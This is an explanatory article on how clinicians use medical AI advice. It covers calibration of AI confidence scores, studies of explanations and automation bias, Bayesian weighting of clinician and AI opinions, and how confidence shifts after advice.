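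A score can also be wrong because a disease is more or less common than it was in the test set. Suppose half of the test polyps were adenomas, and a score of 0.94 correctly meant a 94% chance of an adenoma, or odds of about 16 to 1. In a clinic where only 20% of polyps are adenomas, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 1. The odds after seeing the same image are then about 4 to 1, or 80%. The score is now 14 points too high, even though the AI reads images as well as it did before.

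Hanhart and Zohar point out that a high area under the curve for a whole population doesn't show whether the AI has classified a particular patient correctly. It doesn't show that the scores are calibrated either, because it depends only on their order.

An AI's own confidence can still indicate whether its answer is correct. Among the 303 lesions in *Computer-aided diagnosis system for predicting deeply invasive colorectal cancer*, the AI was right on 95.3% of those it diagnosed with high confidence and 78.2% of the others. The counts behind these percentages give a confidence AUC of about 0.70.

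But whether the AI answered "deep" or "not deep" mattered even more than its confidence level. The published percentages imply that only 31 of the lesions had grown deep into the bowel wall, so a doctor who called every lesion "not deep" would have been right on 90% of them. The AI was right on 251 of the 263 lesions it called "not deep", but on only 19 of the 40 it called "deep". A doctor who knew only that the AI was 89% accurate overall would trust its "deep" answers far too much.

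### How well do language models state their own confidence?

A doctor can ask a language model for a probability, and researchers have begun to test the probabilities that current models give. Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 photographs and clinical details of 200 patients, who each had one of four diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. For each patient, they asked the models to divide 100% among the four diseases.

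| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini Pro 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 86% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.251 | 0.083 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, across groups of answers with similar confidence. Claude was more accurate than Gemini, but its confidence was off by 25 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for Gemini. Assuming the researchers calculated the error for each model's favoured diagnosis, most of Claude's error must have been underconfidence, because it was right 92% of the time and so can't have been overconfident by more than 8 points on average. A doctor who took Claude's probabilities literally would have doubted its diagnoses too much.

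These results may not carry over to a clinic. The models chose among four diseases, and the researchers included 50 patients with each. A real patient might have something else, and some of the four diseases are much rarer than others. Both models' typical mistake was to confuse one of the diseases, linear IgA bullous dermatosis, with another, mucous membrane pemphigoid. Their probabilities could therefore be about right across all 200 patients but well off for patients with linear IgA bullous dermatosis.

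### What people do with scores

*Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (van der Zander et al., 2024) tested whether a calibrated score improves endoscopists' trust in an AI. Twenty-three endoscopists diagnosed 60 polyps. After each diagnosis, they saw the AI's prediction, with or without a score, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%, and they adopted the AI's prediction in 183 of 501 disagreements. Adding a score made them less likely to adopt the prediction, except when the score was above 60.

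The score ran from 0 for benign to 100 for premalignant or malignant, so a score of 5 indicated high confidence that the polyp was benign. Some endoscopists might have mistaken a 5 for low confidence, which would explain why low scores made them less willing to accept the AI's answer. Or they may have been cautious, since it is safer to accept a warning about a polyp than a reassurance.

Endoscopists adopted a right prediction or disregarded a wrong one in 244 of the 501 disagreements (48.7%). The researchers describe such appropriate trust as common, but tossing a coin at every disagreement would score about 50%. If all 23 endoscopists diagnosed all 60 polyps, the rise in accuracy equals about 101 diagnoses, so roughly 142 of the 183 switches were improvements and 41 were mistakes. On these figures, the AI was right in about 70% of the disagreements, and the endoscopists would have done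 better by always adopting its prediction.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI displays misleading confidence. In a non-clinical experiment, 184 members of the public solved 20 logic puzzles, then saw advice from a simulated AI that displayed high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on half of the puzzles. The researchers called the AI's confidence "calibrated" if it was high for right advice or low for wrong advice, and "miscalibrated" if it was the other way round. This distinction is closer to discrimination than to calibration, because the labels weren't probabilities.

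Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the advice came with calibrated confidence, but by only 2 where the confidence was miscalibrated. People who had started with a wrong answer rejected right advice more often than they accepted it when it came with low confidence, and accepted it more often than they rejected it when it came with high confidence. People who had started with a right answer usually kept it, even when wrong advice came with high confidence.

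Each participant saw eight calibrated labels and seven miscalibrated ones, so a high or low label gave almost no indication of whether the advice was right, but people followed the labels anyway. A displayed score therefore changes how readily people accept an answer, whether or not the score is informative. Before a hospital shows doctors such a score, it should test the score on its own patients.

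### Explanations

For *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it was important for an AI to explain itself. Yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested.

An explanation that helps a doctor check an AI's answer should lead her to accept more right advice and less wrong advice, whereas one that only persuades her will lead her to accept more of both. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the second pattern among 623 lay people. Each person judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of them, and people made their first judgment either with or without it. The table shows how AI assistance changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

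| What accompanied the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the areas that influenced the answer | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The language model's explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, they produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the score alone. If the benefit and harm stayed the same size, the explanations would help more than the score alone whenever the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases.

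The explanations couldn't reveal much about the AI's reasoning because one system made the diagnosis and another, GPT-4V, justified it afterwards. When the first system mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, GPT-4V matched the mole's features to the criteria for melanoma. Such an explanation shows that someone could argue for the diagnosis, which is often true of wrong diagnoses too.

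Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and about 21.5 percentage points more often with it. The researchers report that experienced physicians were resilient to misleading explanations and benefited whether the AI was right or wrong.

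Expertise may explain the difference between the two groups, but so may the tasks, which the researchers say are not directly comparable. Wrong advice lowers accuracy only when it changes an answer that would otherwise have been right. The lay people's accuracy could fall by 21 points because it started at about 70%, while the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5% and could fall by at most 11.5 points.

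*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, found that an AI's explanations can mislead even people with medical training. In the experiment, 257 medical students read 15 written cases and chose a medication from five options, so it tested treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy by 4.9 points and made them more certain.

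In a study by Khanna and colleagues, explanations of an AI's advice raised students' accuracy by about 3.3 points overall but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Showing probabilities didn't solve this problem. When the advice was wrong, an explanation lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points if it came with probabilities (such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A") and by 3.1 points if it came with a single recommendation. The researchers suggest showing explanations only when the AI is highly confident, but that will work only if its confidence predicts whether it is right.

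Two other experiments also found little sign that explanations help people detect the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, but their effect on whether people followed the AI's advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right on 49.8% of tasks after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation.

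### Does the format of an explanation matter?

The most favourable evidence comes from radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The ranges in the table cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

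| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | Five possible diagnoses with brief reasons | One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone (points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

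Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They did better because they accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often and because GPT-4 gave them more correct diagnoses.

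The figures for wrong diagnoses are also uncertain because they rest on only five, seven and four cases in the three formats. These weren't the same cases in each format, and radiologists may have reached some of the same wrong diagnoses unaided. Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists were right on 90%, 96% and 94% of those cases with the three formats, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It kept an advantage in another analysis of all the cases that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. So the format may matter, but the experiment doesn't establish that reasoning helps radiologists catch errors.

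An explanation is probably most useful when it points to something a doctor can check. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with ones based on typical examples. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study by Lebovitz and colleagues of three radiology departments, only one of which had radiologists who investigated the AI's unexplained answers. They were reading chest CT scans, and could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans. Radiologists reading a single X-ray of a hand had almost nothing to investigate.

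### Fluent wording

In conversation, fluency can be a reasonable sign of knowledge, because people often hesitate or hedge when they are unsure. Khanna and colleagues argue that this sign is unreliable for language models, which write equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers. If so, a doctor can't tell whether an answer is correct from how well its explanation reads.

The quality of an AI's rationale still influences readers. Song's team rated the models' rationales for the chest cases. According to AuntMinnie, readers were less likely to reject a right suggestion when its rationale was better (odds ratio 0.79), but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). For a reader who would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 means accepting 42%. In one case, the model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the lining of the lung for a synovial sarcoma.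 Its rationale scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

Factual errors in an AI's written reasoning don't seem to deter readers much either. When GPT-4 gave Spitzer's radiologists a correct diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, they agreed with the diagnosis 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% if it wasn't. Xu's lay participants likewise trusted a language model's poor explanations more than poor heat maps or poorly chosen similar images, at least when the AI was right.

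In Song's study, readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). As with the experienced radiologists who read mammograms, this may be because they knew more about the cases rather than because they were better at spotting flaws in a persuasive rationale.

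## Do people weight their own and the AI's opinion by reliability?

A clinician could know exactly how reliable she and an AI are on a given case and still combine the two opinions badly. Probability theory gives a rule for combining them. She starts with the odds that her own diagnosis is right and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the AI's answer, which compares how often the AI gives that answer when she is right with how often it does so when she is wrong:

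Odds after advice = odds before advice × likelihood ratio of the AI's answer

Suppose an endoscopist is 70% sure that a polyp is an adenoma, which is odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. The AI is right on 85% of polyps, and it classifies this one as a non-adenoma. It gives that label to 15% of adenomas and 85% of other polyps, so the likelihood ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18. Multiplying her odds by this ratio gives about 0.41, or a 29% probability of adenoma, so she should switch to the AI's diagnosis.

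| Her confidence in "adenoma" | AI's accuracy | Chance of adenoma if the AI disagrees | Chance of adenoma if the AI agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | 29% | 93% |
| 90% | 85% | 61% | 98% |
| 70% | 60% | 61% | 78% |

In the second and third rows she should keep her own diagnosis. With two possible answers, the rule amounts to siding with whoever is more likely to be right about this polyp. The calculation also shows how sure she should be afterwards. An endoscopist who was 90% sure and overrules the AI should then be only 61% sure.

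The rule depends on accurate inputs. Suppose a clinician says she is 90% confident but is right on only 80% of the polyps she says this about. If she relies on her stated confidence, she will keep her diagnosis when the AI disagrees. Her true chance of being right is then 41%, so she should switch.

The more likely diagnosis doesn't always determine what to do, either. If missing an adenoma does three times as much harm as removing a harmless polyp, she should remove any polyp with more than a 25% chance of being an adenoma. In the first row of the table, she should accept that the AI is probably right and remove the polyp anyway. A researcher who recorded only the removal would think she had ignored the advice.

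### What the simple calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the AI is equally accurate on both kinds of polyp. Suppose instead that it correctly classifies 95% of adenomas but only 75% of other polyps. Its average accuracy is still 85% if half the polyps are adenomas, but a "non-adenoma" result is now much stronger evidence than an "adenoma" result, because the AI seldom misclassifies an adenoma. The likelihood ratio for a "non-adenoma" result falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.07. Even an endoscopist who was 90% sure of an adenoma should then switch to the AI's diagnosis, because the chance that she is right drops to 38%.

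The AI's 85% accuracy also has to hold for polyps like this one. If the AI is right on only 65% of the polyps that she is 70% sure about, perhaps because the same blurred images are hard for both of them to classify, the chance of an adenoma after the AI disagrees is 56%, and she should keep her answer.

Finally, the calculation assumes that, among the polyps she is 70% sure about, the AI is no more likely to be wrong when she is wrong. Among 1,000 such polyps, if the errors are independent, 45 of the AI's 150 mistakes fall on polyps that she also gets wrong. If the true number is 100, agreement is weaker evidence that she is right, as the previous section explained, and her diagnosis is right in 87% of agreements instead of 93%. She is also right in only 20% of disagreements instead of 29%, because fewer of the AI's mistakes fall on polyps she gets right. In this example, shared errors change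 how sure she should be but not which diagnosis she should choose. They can do more harm when the AI gives a probability instead of a label, as the radiologists below found.

### When is it worth overruling the AI?

A clinician who applied the rule with accurate inputs would never do worse on average than one who always followed the AI, because always following it is one of her options. Real clinicians apply the rule imperfectly, so overruling the AI may cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree on 100 cases with two possible diagnoses, and she follows the AI 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong.

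| AI right in | Score if she always follows it | Score with her selective following |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 disagreements | 70 | 56 + 15 = 71 |
| 80 of 100 disagreements | 80 | 64 + 10 = 74 |

The clinician is equally able to tell right advice from wrong in both rows, but using that ability gains her one point in the first row and loses her six in the second. Overruling the AI helps only when she catches more of its errors than she rejects of its right answers. She breaks even when the AI is right in about 71% of their disagreements.

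That figure is lower than the AI's overall accuracy because disagreements include a large share of its mistakes. If she is right on 80% of all cases and her errors are independent of the AI's, an AI with 90% accuracy is right in 69% of their disagreements, just below her break-even point. With 95% accuracy, the AI is right in 83% of them, well above that point.

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 34 students diagnosed three written cases before and after consulting ChatGPT-4o. The model's first suggestion was right 73 times out of 102. The students discarded 8 of those right suggestions, but their final answers were right 14 of the 29 times the model was wrong, so they finished with 79 correct diagnoses, six more than the model.

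The other trial concerned Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, asked 22 endoscopists to judge from videos whether patients with the condition had early cancer or precancerous changes. The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of diagnoses, with one diagnosis in each pair made without the AI and one made with it. With the AI's help, the endoscopists were right in 770 cases. They were wrong in 165 cases where the AI was right, and right in only 55 where it was wrong, so they would have been right in 880 cases if they had always followed the AI.

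The endoscopists' choices in disagreements explain the shortfall. They switched to the AI's diagnosis only slightly more often when it was right and they had been wrong (86 of 240 cases, 36%) than when it was wrong and they had been right (20 of 70, 29%). The AI was right in 77% of disagreements. Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" would have added correct assessments in around 16% of all cases, but this leaves out the 55 right answers that the endoscopists would have lost. The net gain would have been about 11 percentage points.

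The students' success did not extend to every case. ChatGPT's errors were concentrated in one case, that of a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, for whom it usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis. The share of students who diagnosed her correctly fell from 73.5% before they consulted ChatGPT to 52.9% afterwards.

### How radiologists weighted an AI's predictions

The most detailed comparison of clinicians with the rule is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability that each patient had certain abnormalities, such as a cloudy patch in the lung. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. The reference diagnosis came from the average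 opinion of five chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could use new information, and they knew things the AI didn't.

The average was flat, but the AI helped radiologists on some X-rays and made them worse on others. It helped when its prediction was confident that an abnormality was absent. It made them worse when its prediction was uncertain, or when they had been confident without it that nothing was there. Someone who followed the rule would not be harmed by an uncertain prediction, because she would give it little or no weight.

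To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues took the logarithm of the rule, which turns the multiplication into an addition, and gave each opinion a weight:

log odds after advice = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds before advice

Under the rule for combining independent evidence, the radiologist's own opinion and the AI's each get a weight of 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the actual weights from the 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without the AI. In the version of the model that fitted best, the weight on the radiologists' own opinion (d) was 0.88 and the weight on the AI's (b) was 0.26, so they gave their own opinion nearly full weight and the AI's about a quarter of it. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI automation neglect.

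An endoscopist with these weights is 70% sure of an adenoma, and an AI that is right 85% of the time disagrees. Her confidence should drop to 29%, but it drops only to 57%, so she keeps her diagnosis. She would switch only if the AI were right about 95% of the time or more.

Neglect alone can't explain why the AI did harm. A radiologist who takes her own opinion at face value and gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. If she moves far enough to change her decision, someone following the rule would have changed it too, so she misses some of the benefit but doesn't end up worse than she started.

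Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to a second error, treating the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what the radiologist has already seen. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. Taken alone, that prediction suggests disease. But suppose the radiologist has already noticed a shadow that raised the AI's estimate, and on X-rays with such a shadow the AI typically gives 60% when the disease is present and 30% when it is absent. Then the 30% should make her less sure of the disease. If she forgets that the AI's estimate already reflects the shadow, she becomes more sure.

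The researchers estimate that the AI's prediction pointed toward the wrong answer in 22.5% of readings. In another 52%, it pointed toward the right answer but seemed stronger evidence than it was. AI assistance increased the radiologists' average error in both groups of readings and reduced it in the remaining quarter. The average reduction was nearly three times as large as the average increase, so the two almost cancelled out overall.

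This account fits the data much better than the alternatives Agarwal and colleagues tried, but they didn't preregister the modelling, and the account describes what radiologists reported, not how they reasoned. Another possible explanation is that the radiologists underestimated the AI, but they had seen 50 example cases and a summary of its performance, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

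The weights also differed between radiologists, and 48% of them did better with the AI than without it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later reanalysis in which radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy benefited more from the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

### Other comparisons with the rule

Neglect is not universal, since the endoscopists who diagnosed polyps switched in 69% of disagreements. An older study found a rate between these extremes. In *Do physicians value decision support?*, Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) had 52 dermatologists rate 25 skin lesions and recommend whether to cut each one out, then showed them a computer's rating and recommendation. They changed their diagnosis in 24% of disagreements.

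The dermatologists were significantly less likely to follow the computer when they had been confident in their own diagnosis. This is consistent with the rule if their confidence tracked their accuracy, but dermatologists whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy would behave the same way. More experienced dermatologists were also slightly less willing to change. Dreiseitl and Binder concluded that physicians are "quite susceptible" to such systems, but the 24% alone can't show whether they switched too readily.

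The dermatologists were no more willing to accept advice to remove a lesion than advice to leave it, which fits the rule less well than their other findings. Missing a melanoma is usually far worse than removing a harmless mole, so one would expect doctors to need less persuading to remove a lesion.

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 members of the public to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, and gave them guidance that was right for exactly half of the faces. This guidance was uninformative (it had a likelihood ratio of 1), so the ideal response was to ignore it. On average, participants' answers matched the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. The researchers took this as evidence that people used the guidance strategically.

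The gap of 13 faces doesn't support that conclusion, because people who are usually right agree more often with correct guidance even if they ignore it. In an earlier study, people without guidance were right 67% of the time. At that accuracy, people who ignored the guidance would agree with it on 26.8 faces when it was right and 13.2 when it was wrong, a gap of 13.6. The guidance seems to have led people to agree with it on about four more faces in each group, which left their accuracy at 66%. Those who reported always using it did worse than the rest. Whether people thought the guidance came from an AI or from other people made no detectable difference, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

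People can also use their sense of their own reliability before seeing any advice, by choosing which cases to hand over to an AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, using classification tasks on which the AI did better than people. People and the AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to delegate, but not when people chose.

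When people decide which cases to delegate to an AI, the results can be worse than the AI's alone. Suppose a person is right on 80% of cases and the AI on 90%. If she keeps half of the cases at random, the pair will be right on 85%. To improve on the AI, she has to keep only cases on which she is more reliable than it is, and there may be few of them. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, attributes the poor results to a lack of "metaknowledge". People couldn't assess their own capabilities correctly, so they kept the wrong cases. The researchers distinguish this from a reluctance to use AI, which a person might at least be aware of.

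Two further experiments support the link between self-knowledge and good use of advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a study of 249 people. Those who overestimated their competence relied too little on an AI. In another study, people with better-calibrated confidence relied on the AI more rationally, and the human-AI pair performed better. Both results fit the calculation above, in which an overconfident endoscopist keeps a diagnosis she should have given up.

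### Letting a formula combine the opinions

If clinicians weight the opinions badly, a hospital could let a formula do it. The clinician gives her own probability without seeing the AI's, and the formula combines the two:

log odds of disease = constant + w₁ × her probability + w₂ × the AI's probability

A statistician chooses the weights by fitting the formula to past cases with known answers. If the two opinions largely repeat each other, the fitted weights take that into account, so nobody has to judge the overlap case by case.

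Agarwal and colleagues calculated how well such a formula would perform with their radiologists. They measured performance by diagnostic AUC, the chance that a patient with the abnormality gets a higher probability than a patient without it. The AI alone scored 0.85, and the formula scored 0.88, higher than 86% of the radiologists. The gain over the AI is modest, and it may be slightly overstated if the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same readings. Still, radiologists who saw the AI's predictions and combined them with their own judgment did not improve on average.

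A formula can correct poor calibration but not poor discrimination. If a radiologist says "90%" whenever the true chance is 80%, the formula can adjust her 90% to 80%. If she says "90%" about everything, it can only treat all her opinions as equally reliable. So her insight still matters, although she no longer has to know how it compares with the AI's.

The formula is difficult to use in practice because the radiologist has to give a probability for every case and the hospital needs enough reliable reference diagnoses to set the weights. The radiologist might also learn to exaggerate, reporting 95% when she believes 80%, if she thinks the formula gives her too little influence. Agarwal and colleagues mention this possibility and leave it for later research.

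### Letting the AI allocate the cases

Another option is to decide who reads which case. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out the best policy for a hospital that could look at the AI's prediction and then assign the case to the AI, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who also sees the prediction. They counted $10 for the radiologist's time and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

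For cloudy patches in the lung, the AI should decide almost all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The policy that made the fewest costly errors was more accurate than having radiologists read every X-ray, and saved $4.90 per case. The main reason to withhold the prediction is that radiologists use it badly. If they followed the rule, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's help.

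This resembles the arrangement that worked for Fügener and colleagues, in which the AI delegated to people. In both, the AI must reliably identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. An AI that gave wrong diagnoses with high confidence for some kinds of patient would keep cases it should pass on.

The policy was calculated from experimental readings, and that study has not led any hospital to test it. It applies to one abnormality at a time, whereas an X-ray may show several. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew that the AI had sent them only the cases that were hard for it. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, has nevertheless taken up the general idea. RSNA (2025), the Radiological Society of North America, reports that he and the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote an editorial that year calling for a clear separation between the roles of AI and radiologists.

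### What should happen to confidence after advice?

Most clinicians who use an AI will still make the final diagnosis themselves after seeing its answer, so they need to know how sure to be of that diagnosis. Several studies report that AI advice makes people more confident, which isn't an error in itself.

Suppose the endoscopist is 70% sure of her diagnosis on each of 100 polyps, and the AI is right on 85 of them. The AI agrees with her on 64, and she should then be 93% sure. On the other 36, she should adopt the AI's answer and be 71% sure. Her average confidence and her accuracy both rise from 70% to 85%. Before the advice, she was equally sure about every polyp, so her confidence had an AUC of 0.5. Afterwards, she is surer when the two opinions match, and the AUC is 0.70. Good use of advice should therefore make confidence a better guide to correctness.

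In an early pilot study that gave reason for concern, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 2021) showed 50 British general practitioners ten skin lesions with advice from a fictitious AI, which was wrong on two of them.

| Lesions | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five everyday cases, AI right | 73.6% | 86.8% | +12.7 |
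| Three uncertain cases, AI right | 37.5% | 54% | +1.5 |
| Two cases, AI wrong | 46% | 22% | +5.7 |

The changes in confidence didn't follow the changes in accuracy. The doctors improved most on the uncertain cases but felt hardly any surer. When the AI misled them, their confidence rose by 5.7 points, though the rise was not statistically significant. Some of it might have been sensible, since a doctor who had already made the same mistake as the AI would see it agree with her. But the doctors lost more than half of their correct diagnoses on these lesions, and they could not have told this from their average confidence. There were only two such lesions, so the result could depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

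In the Barrett's trial, endoscopists seem to have gained about as much confidence when they abandoned a right diagnosis as when they corrected a wrong one. On a scale from 0 to 9, their average confidence rose from 3.44 to 4.23 after corrections and from 2.80 to 3.77 after harmful changes. The second increase was slightly larger, but there were only 31 harmful changes, so the difference could be due to chance. Final confidence was still about half a point lower after harmful changes, so it may have been weakly linked to correctness.

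Some of the endoscopists watched the videos first with the AI and then without it. They were less confident without it, but no less accurate. Roser and colleagues suggest that automation bias may raise confidence without improving results. But losing a second opinion ought to make a person less sure, even if she gives the same answer. The confidence ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't show whether the endoscopists were too confident with the AI or not confident enough without it.

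The rheumatology trial directly tested whether students' confidence still tracked correctness after they consulted ChatGPT. Their average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the scale is read as a percentage, their average confidence was close to their accuracy both times, 6 points too high before the advice and 7 points too low after it.

After the students received ChatGPT's advice, their confidence no longer seems to have helped identify which of their diagnoses were wrong. Before the advice, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 1.6. Afterwards, it multiplied them by 1.03, which is almost no change. In a separate group of 34 students who worked without ChatGPT, confidence was a good guide to correctness. Looking only at the averages would hide this problem, because they suggest that the students who received advice knew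 how well they were doing.

This result is firmer in one of Roemer and colleagues' two analyses than in the other, though the estimate is the same in both. When they compare students before and after the advice, the 95% interval runs from a halving of the odds per point to a doubling, which includes the earlier value of 1.6. When they compare students with and without ChatGPT, the interval runs only from about 0.8 to 1.4. The p-value for the first analysis fits the narrower interval better, so the wide one may be a mistake. Even so, the study had only three cases, and most of the wrong answers that ChatGPT encouraged came from one of them.

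The loss probably occurred because the students adopted the model's apparent confidence along with its diagnosis. When a student is unsure because she doesn't recognise a disease, her doubt is informative. If a fluent answer removes that doubt whether or not the answer is right, her confidence reflects how persuasive the model was. Two students who had recognised the rheumatoid arthritis continued to doubt the model, asked it about the age limit for juvenile idiopathic arthritis, and kept their own diagnosis.

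Experiments outside medicine have had similar results. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In the first experiment, 200 participants could choose whether to see an AI's plan. Those who asked for it tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI, which is sensible as far as it goes. In the second, 300 people were randomly assigned to receive advice or not, and receiving it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

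The researchers had removed an important step from every AI plan. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans and were more confident in them, but tended to miss the omission. Their added confidence was not necessarily unfounded, since their plans may well have been better in other respects.

Koch describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, in which people solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated their scores. In the first experiment, those with a language model scored about 3 points higher than people normally do without one, but they still overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The usual tendency for the weakest performers to overestimate the most shrank or vanished. Since participants estimated a total score, the experiments show overconfidence but not whether people knew which of their answers were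 wrong.

Koch reports another experiment, by Li and colleagues, in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. Participants who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after it was gone, when they had only their own judgement to rely on. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not remove it. The shift could be reasonable while the AI is giving advice, since a calibrated AI's high confidence should make a person surer of an answer they both gave, but that doesn't justify greater confidence when the person is judging alone.
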